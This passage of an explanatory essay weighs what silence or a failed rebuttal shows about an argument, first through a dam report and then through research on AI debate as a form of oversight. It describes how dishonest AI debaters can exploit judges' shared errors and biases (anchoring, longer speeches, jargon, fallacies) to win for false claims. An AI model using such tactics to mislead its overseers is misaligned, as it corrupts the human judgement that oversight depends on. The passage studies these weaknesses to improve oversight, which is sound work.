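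All these protocols also depend on the judge recognising when a set of sub-claims, if Alice has answered them correctly, would settle the claim. A councillor might agree too quickly that a majority of published studies decides whether the clay is firm, even though most of them tested a different sort of clay. The debate would then correctly establish what most studies found, but not whether the clay in question is firm.

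The judge must also answer the last, smallest question correctly. If she wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs, so the judge would have to compare the number of losses with the number her own mistakes would produce. More runs help with such random mistakes. In the slides for their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a harder case as future work, in which debaters exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. If Alice can arrange her argument so that all its falsehoods end in such questions, Bob will keep drawing the falsehoods and the judge will keep accepting them.

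## Whether critics would have spoken and been heard

In the debate protocols, Bob always reports the errors he finds, and the judge always hears him. But an engineer who finds a flaw in the dam report may keep it to herself or publish it where no councillor will see it.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Victoria overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because if it were true, she would have heard it from the *New York Times* or another newspaper. In *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls such a belief coverage-supported. Coverage is how reliably a community finds facts of some kind and passes them on to a given person.

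Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, uses Victoria's case to explain the five conditions that Goldberg thinks such a belief must meet to count as knowledge. The council could apply them to the dam report:

| Condition | Victoria and the war | The council and the dam report |
|---|---|---|
| Some source tends to report such facts. | Newspapers report wars. | An engineering society publishes criticism of reports on dams. |
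| The source reliably finds and publicises them. | Reporters would soon learn of a war. | Its members examine most reports and find most flaws. |
| The source has had enough time. | About an hour | Perhaps a year |
| The person has come across no such report. | She has seen none. | The file contains no rebuttal. |
| She would have come across one if it existed. | Her internet connection works. | Somebody at the council reads the society's journal. |

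The councillors can confirm the fourth condition by opening the file. The other four determine the rebuttal probability h.

Good coverage of one subject doesn't guarantee good coverage of another. Bayruns García imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in mid-1980s Detroit, who overhears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping black drivers in his neighbourhood for no good reason. Jim rejects this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it, but it is true. Prejudice can stop journalists from uncovering such facts, and social divisions can keep published reports from reaching the people who need them. It is much safer to infer from newspapers' silence that the New York Yankees have not moved to Connecticut. Similarly, a local paper that would report a crack in the dam within a day might never report that an engineer disputes step 61.

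### Whether experts must answer every objection

People also rely on coverage when they ignore objections to what experts say. Suppose a councillor who trusts engineers about dams finds a video attacking their methods and can't tell whether the attack is any good. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) describes a dispute among philosophers about what the councillor needs to keep trusting the engineers.

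John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that we can be rationally sure of an opinion only if others are completely free to contradict it. Ava Thomas Wright (2021) reads Mill as holding that scientists can establish their claims from the evidence alone, but that laypeople, who cannot follow that evidence, have to trust the scientists. To trust them, laypeople need assurance that the scientists can answer every objection that might undermine the proof. Since laypeople can't tell which objections those are, nobody should censor any objection, even a bad one.

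Hrishikesh Joshi (2025) also requires experts to actually answer objections in public, even poor ones, because laypeople need to see the answers. Joshi thinks experts need to see them too, since each knows only a narrow field and must trust specialists in others, as a specialist in concrete must trust one in clay.

Levy replies that seeing the answers would not help, because a person who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from a misleading one either. This seems right for much of the dam report, where the objection and the answer might each be ten pages of soil mechanics. But the claim is too strong in general, because an answer can point to something a layperson can check, such as a passage in a story that the other side left out.

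Levy thinks the councillor can ignore the video, even if nobody has answered it, as long as she is justified in believing three things:

1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have done so.
3. If it had changed expert opinion, she would have heard by now.

The third claim fails in two examples. The UN's climate panel estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius. If a video says the true range is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, a layperson can't dismiss it for lack of news coverage, because no newspaper would report so small a revision. The lack of coverage also wouldn't help her dismiss a video that dates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to about 2500 BCE instead of 1627–1600 BCE, since specialists might change their minds without making the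 news. Levy concludes that coverage protects only the broad outlines of beliefs that matter to public policy.

The three claims can also be merely probable. If each has a 0.9 chance of holding for a good objection, there is a 0.73 chance that the councillor would have heard of a change in expert opinion. If she has heard of no change, she should divide the odds that the objection is good by about 3.7. If she first gave the video a 5% chance of being right, she should now give it about 1.4%. For the eruption, the third claim might have only a 0.1 chance of holding. With the other two still at 0.9, her 5% should fall only to 4.6%.

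Levy derives the first two claims from the assumption that the councillor is justified in thinking the experts reliable, so those claims can't reassure her if she doubts it. She could instead look at how the profession has treated good objections in the past. For example, HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme the day after researchers announced an attack on it.

Levy also admits that coverage depends on how well experts and news organisations work, and that a person may be wrong about this without noticing. Someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science may feel just as well informed as someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science. Jim was no more aware than Victoria that anything was missing from his newspaper. Levy thinks we have to accept this risk, since nobody can do without trusting experts.

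### When the argument is itself the objection

Nobody has refuted the argument in the video, but Levy's reasoning counts against it, because a good argument would probably have changed the experts' minds.

A judge who meets a new argument must therefore weigh the lack of a rebuttal against the lack of expert acceptance. Let a be the chance that, if the argument were sound, she would have heard by now that experts had accepted it. If experts never accept flawed arguments or rebut sound ones, hearing of neither an acceptance nor a rebuttal has a likelihood ratio of (1 − a)/(1 − h). This supports the argument only if h is greater than a.

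Suppose most engineers think that a dam on this kind of clay should stay empty, and the firm's report argues that they are wrong. If the report were sound, there might be a 0.5 chance that the profession would have changed its guidance by now and that the council would know. If it were flawed, there might be only a 0.2 chance of a rebuttal, since engineers seldom refute reports that contradict their textbooks. If the council has heard of neither a change nor a rebuttal, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and a councillor who began at even odds should drop to 38% confidence that the report is sound.

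If the report instead applies methods that engineers already accept, nobody would announce accepting it, so a is close to zero. With h still at 0.2, the ratio is 1.25 and belief rises to 56%.

### Pressure to keep quiet

Joshi's *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022) asks what we should believe when people have reasons not to share evidence against our view. The main example is also about a dam. Three engineers look after it, and local politicians are so proud of it that nobody likes to cast doubt on it. All three know that the builders used proper materials and that the structural engineering is good. One also knows that rainfall has been unusually high, the second that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe is poorly maintained.

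If all these reasons have equal weight, each engineer can rationally conclude that the dam will hold, because each has two reasons to think so and only one to think that it will break. Together, however, they have three reasons to expect a break and only two to expect the dam to hold. None of them has a refutation to publish, only a worry that seems too small to justify the trouble that raising it would cause.

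Joshi compares this to drawing ten marbles from the top of a jar of 100 and getting eight blue and two red. You could be fairly confident that most of the marbles are blue, unless you learned that the red ones are heavier and tend to sink. If a red marble were only a fifth as likely as a blue one to reach the top, you would estimate that there are ten red marbles in the jar for every eight blue.

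Joshi concludes that such pressure is a reason to be less confident, though other evidence may cancel it. In the first calculation for the dam report, an engineer who found the flaw had a 0.7 chance of reporting it. If pressure lowers this to 0.1, h falls from 0.25 to about 0.04, and belief after silence is 51% instead of 57%. A councillor who learns about the pressure should give up most of the confidence she gained from the silence. She shouldn't conclude that the report is flawed unless people are more likely to apply such pressure when they have a flaw to hide.

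Pressure can also stop people from looking for counterevidence. Mill wrote that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Evidence against Newton's theory existed in 1859, but nobody would have found it if a physicist's career had depended on leaving the theory alone. Mill thought that the loss of their livelihood could silence people as effectively as prison.

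The council also cannot tell from public discussion how many engineers have doubts. Joshi describes the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence", in which people who think their opinion is losing ground stop expressing it. This makes the opinion look rarer than it is, so more people stop. A view can disappear from public discussion this way even if many people hold it.

One objection is that pressure sometimes protects people from misleading evidence. In an example Joshi takes from the philosopher Endre Begby, a small study links a vaccine to autism, although experts know better analyses have found no link. Joshi accepts that discouraging people from spreading the study might do good, but only if the experts who dismiss it are free to disagree with one another. Levy likewise thinks coverage can survive some censorship of social media, as long as experts have considered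 the censored objections. On either view, a council could keep letters from cranks off its agenda if a competent engineer reads them first. It should worry much more if engineers who criticise the firm lose their next contract.

A scholar writing for Trellis met this kind of fear after finding mistakes in a landmark study of sustainability. The scholar asked colleagues to help persuade the study's authors to respond. Few answered, and one eminent professor admitted, "I'm too much of a coward." The scholar then pointed out on LinkedIn that the study had labelled a key finding statistically significant when it was not, and the journal published a correction within days. The colleagues' silence did not show that they thought the study was right.

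Other critics decide that a rebuttal isn't worth writing. The blog Southern Fried Science describes a paper whose analysis it considered deeply flawed. Most of the scientists who could have rebutted the paper chose not to. The blog suggests that some were too busy with paid work, some feared a rebuttal would raise the paper's citation count, and some thought hardly anyone would read it anyway.

The law can also keep critics quiet. If the engineering firm often sues its critics, an engineer who is right may still have to pay lawyers to prove it. The firm's former employees know the report best, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements. Others may keep a flaw secret because they can profit from it, as a spy who has broken a cipher can. The council could offer to pay critics' legal costs, pay for criticism, or ask the firm to release its former employees from their agreements. If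 the firm refuses, the councillors should give less weight to those employees' silence.

### Leaving it to somebody else

An engineer who knows about a flaw may feel that she ought to speak. In *The Duty to Object*, Lackey argues that we have a duty to correct false claims for the sake of other people's beliefs, even when nothing practical depends on it. But we can't correct every falsehood we hear, so this is what philosophers call an imperfect duty. Like the duty to give to charity, it leaves us some choice about when to act.

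Lackey thinks the duty to object shrinks when others have already objected and grows when nobody has. This makes sense if everyone can see who has objected. An engineer who reads the dam report at home can't, and she may assume that somebody else has written to the council.

More witnesses can make silence more likely. Suppose each engineer who has found the flaw values its exposure at £10,000, and writing to the council takes £3,000 worth of her time. If she knows she is the only one who has found it, she will write. If others have found it too, each would prefer that someone else write. In an equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, each is indifferent between writing and waiting, which requires a 30% chance that none of the others will write. The chance that nobody writes is then 9% with two engineers and 26% with ten. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

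Lackey says the duty also grows with status, because people with authority are more likely to change minds and have less to lose. She cites an experiment by Kevin Munger (2016), who used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist abuse. People rebuked by an apparently white man with many followers significantly reduced their use of racist slurs. So the council should learn more from the silence of a senior engineer with a secure job than from a trainee's, if both have studied the report.

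People also stop listening to a colleague who objects to everything. A sensible critic will therefore let small errors pass, so her silence is better evidence against a serious flaw than against a minor one.

Sometimes the duty to object leaves a person no choice. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer researcher hears a colleague at a conference speak hopefully about a treatment. She has tried it for three years and found it ineffective and often harmful, so she must speak up. The council could put an engineer in a similar position by naming her as the person responsible for reporting flaws, so that she could no longer assume somebody else would report them.

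### Rebuttals that few readers see

Even a published rebuttal may not reach the people who rely on the original argument. Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011) studied seven prominent fisheries papers from *Nature* or *Science* that had drawn published rebuttals. Other papers had cited the original papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals only 323 times, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On* (2011) adds that only 5% of the citations of the originals were critical, and that citations did not fall after the rebuttals appeared. Some papers cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it rebutted.

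A much larger study had similar results. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected over 3,000 published letters criticising particular papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals. They compared each criticised paper with a similar one from the same journal without a letter. Over the next three years, citations to the two groups grew at about the same rate. In the first years after a letter appeared, only about 10% of papers citing a criticised paper from *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS* also cited the letter. The share was about 15% for the *Physical Review* journals, and both shares then declined.

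Papers that cited both the target and the letter tended to be on topics closer to the target's. A reader from a distant field, who most needs to know about the criticism, is probably the least likely to see it. Chen and colleagues also found that the original authors' replies got even less attention than the letters. A layperson who waits to see experts answer objections, as Joshi recommends, may therefore hear an objection but miss a good answer to it.

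The letters mostly criticized papers that were already popular. In *PNAS*, the average target had more early citations than 68% of comparable papers in the journal. Chen and colleagues think this is most likely because papers with more readers attract more scrutiny. If so, the lack of a published rebuttal is weaker evidence for an obscure paper than for a famous one.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of who has heard a rebuttal, because people may cite a paper for something its critics never disputed. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 article famous for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11% mentioned the projection, which was the controversial part. A rebuttal may also go uncited because it succeeded. *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Reply Paper* warns that after a successful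 refutation, few people will cite either the reply or the original, because the question is settled. That can't have been the usual outcome for the letters in the larger study, because the papers they criticised didn't lose citations.

Paywalls keep some readers from seeing published criticism. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 58 critiques of 39 articles. Of the 26 critiques of freely available articles, seven were behind a paywall, so the public could read the article but not the criticism.

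Retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, have more effect. *Self-correction in science* found that they cut a paper's citations by more than half in the following years, while a failure to replicate a result seems to have a much weaker effect, if any. Even so, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* counted 6,327 post-retraction citations of articles in one area of medicine.

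A judge can learn more from the absence of a rebuttal if she searches for one. Suppose engineers were certain to find and publish any flaw in the dam report, but a councillor who simply waited had only a 0.12 chance of hearing about a published rebuttal. Hearing none would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.88, or about 1.1, in favour of the report. If she instead asked a librarian to look for everything that cites the report, and that search had a 0.9 chance of finding any published rebuttal, finding none would have a ratio of 10.

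The librarian would have to read the critical papers, not just what others say about them. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* looked at how researchers cited three papers that criticised the Hawthorne effect, the claim that people change their behaviour because someone is studying them. Of the works that cited one of these papers, 197 accepted the effect, and 189 of those cited the paper as evidence for the effect.

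## Whether the judge can recognise a good rebuttal

Suppose a librarian brings the council a paper that criticises the report with ten pages of soil mechanics, and the engineers answer with ten pages of their own. The councillors could not follow the report, but they must now decide who is right. If they dismiss a good rebuttal, a flawed report still looks unrebutted, which lowers h. If they believe a bad rebuttal, a sound report looks refuted, which raises f.

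Because of these mistakes, the lack of a successful rebuttal can be weak evidence even when the critics are excellent. Suppose every flawed report draws a good rebuttal, every sound report draws a bad one, and the council receives them all. If a councillor could always tell good rebuttals from bad ones, the lack of a successful rebuttal would prove the report sound. If she accepts 60% of good rebuttals and 40% of bad ones, h is 0.6 and f is 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5, so when no rebuttal succeeds, her belief that the report is sound rises only from 50% to 60%.

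### Two experts and a novice

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can decide between two experts who disagree, when she has no opinion that she trusts enough to use. He thinks the novice can sometimes have reasons for trusting an expert, whereas the philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind.

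Some of what experts say is esoteric, meaning it belongs to their field and the novice can't tell whether it is true. Other statements are exoteric, and she may be able to check them. A councillor can't assess a claim about the shear strength of wet clay, but she can see that the log for borehole 4 is missing from the appendix. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so the novice can seldom judge a conclusion by checking the argument for it.

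Goldman suggests that the councillor can still learn something from how the argument goes. Suppose the farmers' engineer offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the firm presents, while the firm never rebuts hers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. The councillor can't tell whether any of the rebuttals are correct, but she can infer that the farmers' engineer probably knows more, and so that the engineer's conclusion is more likely to be right. She has grounds to think the engineer's reasons are better than the firm's, even though she doesn't share them.

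Goldman calls this an inconclusive sign and warns that quick, smooth replies are an even weaker one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, adds that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as clients do in adversarial courts.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks a convincing rebuttal is of little use as a sign of expertise. A rebuttal that convinces a layperson shows that the speaker knows a little about the subject and argues well, and both can be true of an industry's paid advocate. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

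The disagreement is partly about who takes part. Suppose the better of two ordinary engineers leaves the other without an answer in 40% of disputes, and the worse one does so in 10%. If one of them silences the other, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the one who did it. If the firm and the farmers can each hire a debater who silences opponents 40% of the time, whether or not the side hiring them is right, the ratio is 1. If only the side that is wrong hires debaters, the ratio could be below 1. Levy's main example is the dispute over climate change, where one side has had money for such debaters. The objection has less force when a council picks two engineers at random and neither has practised debating.

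Goldman lists four other things a novice could look at: whether other experts agree, how they rate the two rivals, what each rival stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. Levy accepts that people do use such signs, but argues that they only extend trust we already have. The engineering society's opinion of the farmers' engineer helps a councillor only if she already trusts the society. If she thinks it suffers from groupthink, she would need an engineer's knowledge to find out whether its members rely on one another too much.

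Goldman's novice is also unusually fair-minded. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that philosophers allow experts to vary in competence and honesty but assume that novices are competent and unbiased. They say nobody has systematically studied how novices choose experts, so they turn to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages of any kind. People more readily accept what fits their existing beliefs, although a strong argument can persuade them of a conclusion they dislike. When they are too tired to think carefully, they tend to become more stubborn, not more gullible.

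Stubbornness lowers both h and f. Suppose councillors who like the report accept only half as many rebuttals of either kind, so that h falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and f from 0.4 to 0.2. The lack of a successful rebuttal now has a ratio of 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and should raise belief in the report from 50% to only 53%. But a rebuttal that persuades them is as strong evidence as before, because it is still 1.5 times as likely to succeed against a flawed report as against a sound one.

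### Checking an adviser's answer

A councillor who hears only from the firm might try to check its claims herself by questioning it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how well people do this when the adviser is an AI model. They began with transcripts from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could question a model answered more questions correctly than either unaided people or the model alone. On the factual questions, however, people did best when they never consulted the model, and each further message they sent it was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer.

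Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone without anyone noticing a mistake by the model, and it stops providing oversight once the model knows everything the person knows. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't show that asking questions did harm.

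In a first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of a model, but did no better than if they had accepted its answers, 75% of which were right. The half who could only question the model scored 69%. The other half also saw its arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

In the main experiment, which gave people more time, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers read a long answer by the model GPT-4 and could then research the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups,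 people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong.

A councillor who spends an evening looking for problems with the report may therefore end up more convinced but no better informed. If she reads every document as support for the firm, her failure to find a rebuttal is much weaker evidence that none exists than a librarian's failure would be.

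### Stories the judge could not read

Debate experiments test whether an opponent can help a judge who cannot evaluate an argument. The first results with people came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In the 2023 experiment by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge, and debate did better than consultancy.

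*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models that had read a science fiction story. The judge either only read the debate, read it and could ask questions after each round, or questioned a single consultant. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in all three formats. Making the debaters more persuasive made verdicts more accurate, even though each debater drafted 16 arguments at a time and kept the best one. When a firm tests many drafts in private, its critics' silence can be almost worthless as evidence. In this experiment, however, both sides could select their arguments, so the debater arguing for the truth could also choose its most effective one.

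The judges could not see the story, so they started near chance, and a debater who had read it could tell them something new. The quotations mattered because they were exoteric in Goldman's sense. If a dishonest debater says that the captain never left the ship, the opponent can quote the sentence in which he leaves, and the judge needs no expertise to see who is right. Few steps in the dam report can be settled this way.

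Debate has produced less consistent results when the debaters have no document hidden from the judge. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges that read such debates did not reliably do better than judges that answered the question without a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must give up an existing belief.

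### Debates on unfamiliar science

To test people who may already hold a mistaken belief, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

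Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. Neither had a hidden text. About half the judges in each condition started with the correct general belief about the topic and half with the false one. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy condition, the judge questioned a single model instead of reading a debate.

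The 507 participants were spread over five conditions. The last two rows of this table come from a reanalysis in which Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes:

| Condition | Right before | Right after | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | no |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
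| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | no |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | no |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | yes |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | yes |

The 16-point gain in the first row is the main result, but it is less impressive than it looks. The judges in that group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so new guesses alone would have tended to raise their score. The group had about 92 members, judging by the percentages, which is too few for 57.6% to be reliably above either 50% or the consultancy group's 48.8%.

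The other groups strengthen the case for debate, because they started at about 50% and all improved. Across the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate, roughly 59% of about 320 people were right afterwards, which is hard to attribute to chance. If a judge is right 59% of the time, whichever side is correct, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4.

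In consultancy, people became more confident without becoming more accurate, as did the freelancers who researched GPT-4's wrong answers. A council that hears only the firm should therefore not take its own growing confidence as a sign that it has understood the report.

Confidence was more useful after a debate. In the combined data from two of the debate groups, 61.3% of judgements were correct. Among those made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100, 74% were correct, and at 85 or more, 75% were. A verdict at the higher threshold has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 1.6, but only 27.6% of judgements reach that threshold. The council could act on the verdicts its members feel sure of and pay for more investigation of the rest.

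Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the belief behind a wrong answer. Some judges read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, and were then asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues say this suggests that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points better for these judges, so the benefit could have carried over fully or not at all.

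The design follows *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which divided judges into people with mainstream and sceptical views on subjects such as COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues note that a correct general belief can also mislead. Someone who rightly thinks that masks protect against the virus may reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones, perhaps because it sounds like an attack on masks. Their human judges gained less from debate than those of Carro and colleagues, but they also started out more accurate and had less room to improve.

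The councillors may resemble the sceptics or the believers, depending on what they thought about the reservoir before the report arrived. A councillor who has always wanted it refilled may easily recognise a bad rebuttal but rarely recognise a good one, so both h and f are low for her. A councillor who opposes refilling it may find rebuttals convincing whether or not they are good.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

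Debaters can also make good rebuttals harder to recognise. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four short detective stories. The innocent suspect was always the one readers had suspected most. Each side described the scene, made its accusation and replied to the other. Both sides could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any.

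In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias in the judge:

- It placed information so that the judge's first impression would shape later judgements.
- It made its speeches longer and added another supporting reason.
- It used technical or legal-sounding jargon.
- It used fallacies, such as misstating the opponent's position or offering a false choice between two options.

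This side accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, and those who chose correctly earned an extra 50 cents.

The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This shift is half the difference between the first speaker's win rate when using a technique (67%) and when the opponent used one (50%). Because the techniques worked for both sides, they made winning a less reliable sign of being right.

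None of the four had a significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer speeches, and too few people saw each one to establish whether their effects differed. Liu and colleagues also tried each dialogue on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. An average attempt at rhetoric might therefore have less effect on people. But an advocate who wants to win would select speeches in the same way, and could also tailor them to a particular judge, which Liu and colleagues did not try.

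A shift of this size matters when the judge is weak to begin with. Take the councillor who accepts 60% of good rebuttals and 40% of bad ones, and suppose that the side using these techniques gains 8.6 points:

| Who uses the techniques | h | f | Belief if no rebuttal succeeds | Belief if a rebuttal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Critics of sound reports | 0.60 | 0.49 | 56% | 45% |
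| Authors of flawed reports | 0.51 | 0.40 | 55% | 44% |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.49 | 51% | 49% |

In the last row, the councillor learns almost nothing from the whole dispute. The effects might cancel out if honest speakers used the same techniques, but Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used them.

Warning the judges might help. After giving their verdicts, 88 judges correctly said which side had used a technique. Of these, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. But some of the 88 may have found the side manipulative because they had already decided against it. Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the side, so a warning that relied on judges noticing the technique would miss most cases.

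Judges were also right more often when the side with the truth spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may explain this, but the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories. The pair in which the side with the truth spoke second may have been harder. Earlier work had found that judges favour the second speaker, which is why Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at once.

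Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Physical evidence resembles the quotations in the reading experiments more than a suspect's motive does, because a layperson can see more directly what follows from it. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate. The council could easily try this by asking each side to name the strongest point that a councillor could check in person.

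### Errors that every judge makes

Hearing more councillors helps if they make different mistakes. But some mistakes are common to nearly everyone, and a debater who finds one can use it repeatedly, as Alice could in the debate protocols by steering her falsehoods towards questions that people get wrong.

Debate can tolerate some errors of this kind if the rules let Bob overrule the judge. Suppose nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong, but there is good reason to think they make up at most 10%. Bob may then replace the judge's answers to any 10% of the questions with his own. If Alice still wins, her case did not depend on the judge's errors. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of changes.

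For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies find that the clay stays firm. The judge must decide what each study found, and Bob may overrule the judge on nine of them. If the judge agrees that 66 studies support Alice, at least 57 remain after Bob overrules nine, and Alice keeps her majority. If the judge agrees on only 55, Bob can reduce the number to 46 and Alice loses, even if all 55 really do support her. If Alice's argument were instead a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, Bob could defeat it by overruling the judge on just one.

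Bob can't list in advance every question on which he would overrule the judge, because there may be too many. The rules could instead require saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The judge would check a random sample of questions to make sure the copy doesn't overrule the judge too often.

It is harder to decide what the 10% should be a share of. If it is a share of all the questions people normally answer, Bob can overrule the judge on every question about clay, since such questions make up far less than 10% of the total. Alice would then lose every debate about the dam. Counting only the questions that come up in debates avoids this, but debaters may steer the judge towards strange questions, on which people could be wrong much more often than usual.

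Someone must also measure how often the judge is wrong. For some questions, a team of specialists with plenty of time could answer a sample and compare their answers with the judge's. This would miss any error that the specialists and the judge both make. Developers could also raise Bob's allowance until debates stop giving useful verdicts, then lower it a little. That would give the most protection possible while keeping debates useful, but it might still be too little.

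### Juries

A council could instead ask several people to judge each rebuttal. Condorcet's theorem, the first and simplest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, shows that the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right when the jurors are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But if each juror is more likely to be wrong, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

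In the detective stories, judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. If 101 independent jurors each had a 63% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. If they each had a 41% chance, the majority would be right only about 3% of the time. Adding jurors cancels out random mistakes, but it makes a mistake that jurors tend to share almost certain to decide the verdict.

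In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Jurors with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake, so a debater has to find one argument that fools most of them. They also predict that if jurors share a bias, a majority vote will preserve it, however many jurors there are. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

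The two voting results in Carro and colleagues' data are the closest thing to a test with people. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by each person's confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method. Most of that gain came from the debate, because individuals in the same data were already right 61.3% of the time after reading it. Majority voting added about one point to that figure, and weighted voting added about four.

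Weighting votes by confidence makes sense when confident people are more often right, as they were in these debates. It could do harm after a consultancy, which made people confident without making them accurate. The UK AISI, a government institute for AI security, asks in its research agenda whether giving more weight to confident human ratings would also improve the training of AI systems.

Discussion did not help. People who talked in small groups after the debate were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% after. Those who talked with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Juries of AI models may gain even less from having more members. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

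Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge more often endorses wrong answers or rejects right ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) counted these errors separately for AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, at least 70% of the errors were endorsements of wrong answers. A judge with this pattern of errors mainly has a low h. A judge who more often rejected right answers would mainly have a high f, and would need protection from bad critics more than help understanding good ones.

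A council can adjust the balance by choosing how many jurors must accept a rebuttal before it counts as successful. Suppose each of three jurors independently accepts 60% of good rebuttals and 40% of bad ones:

| Rebuttal succeeds if accepted by | h | f | Belief if no rebuttal succeeds | Belief if a rebuttal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
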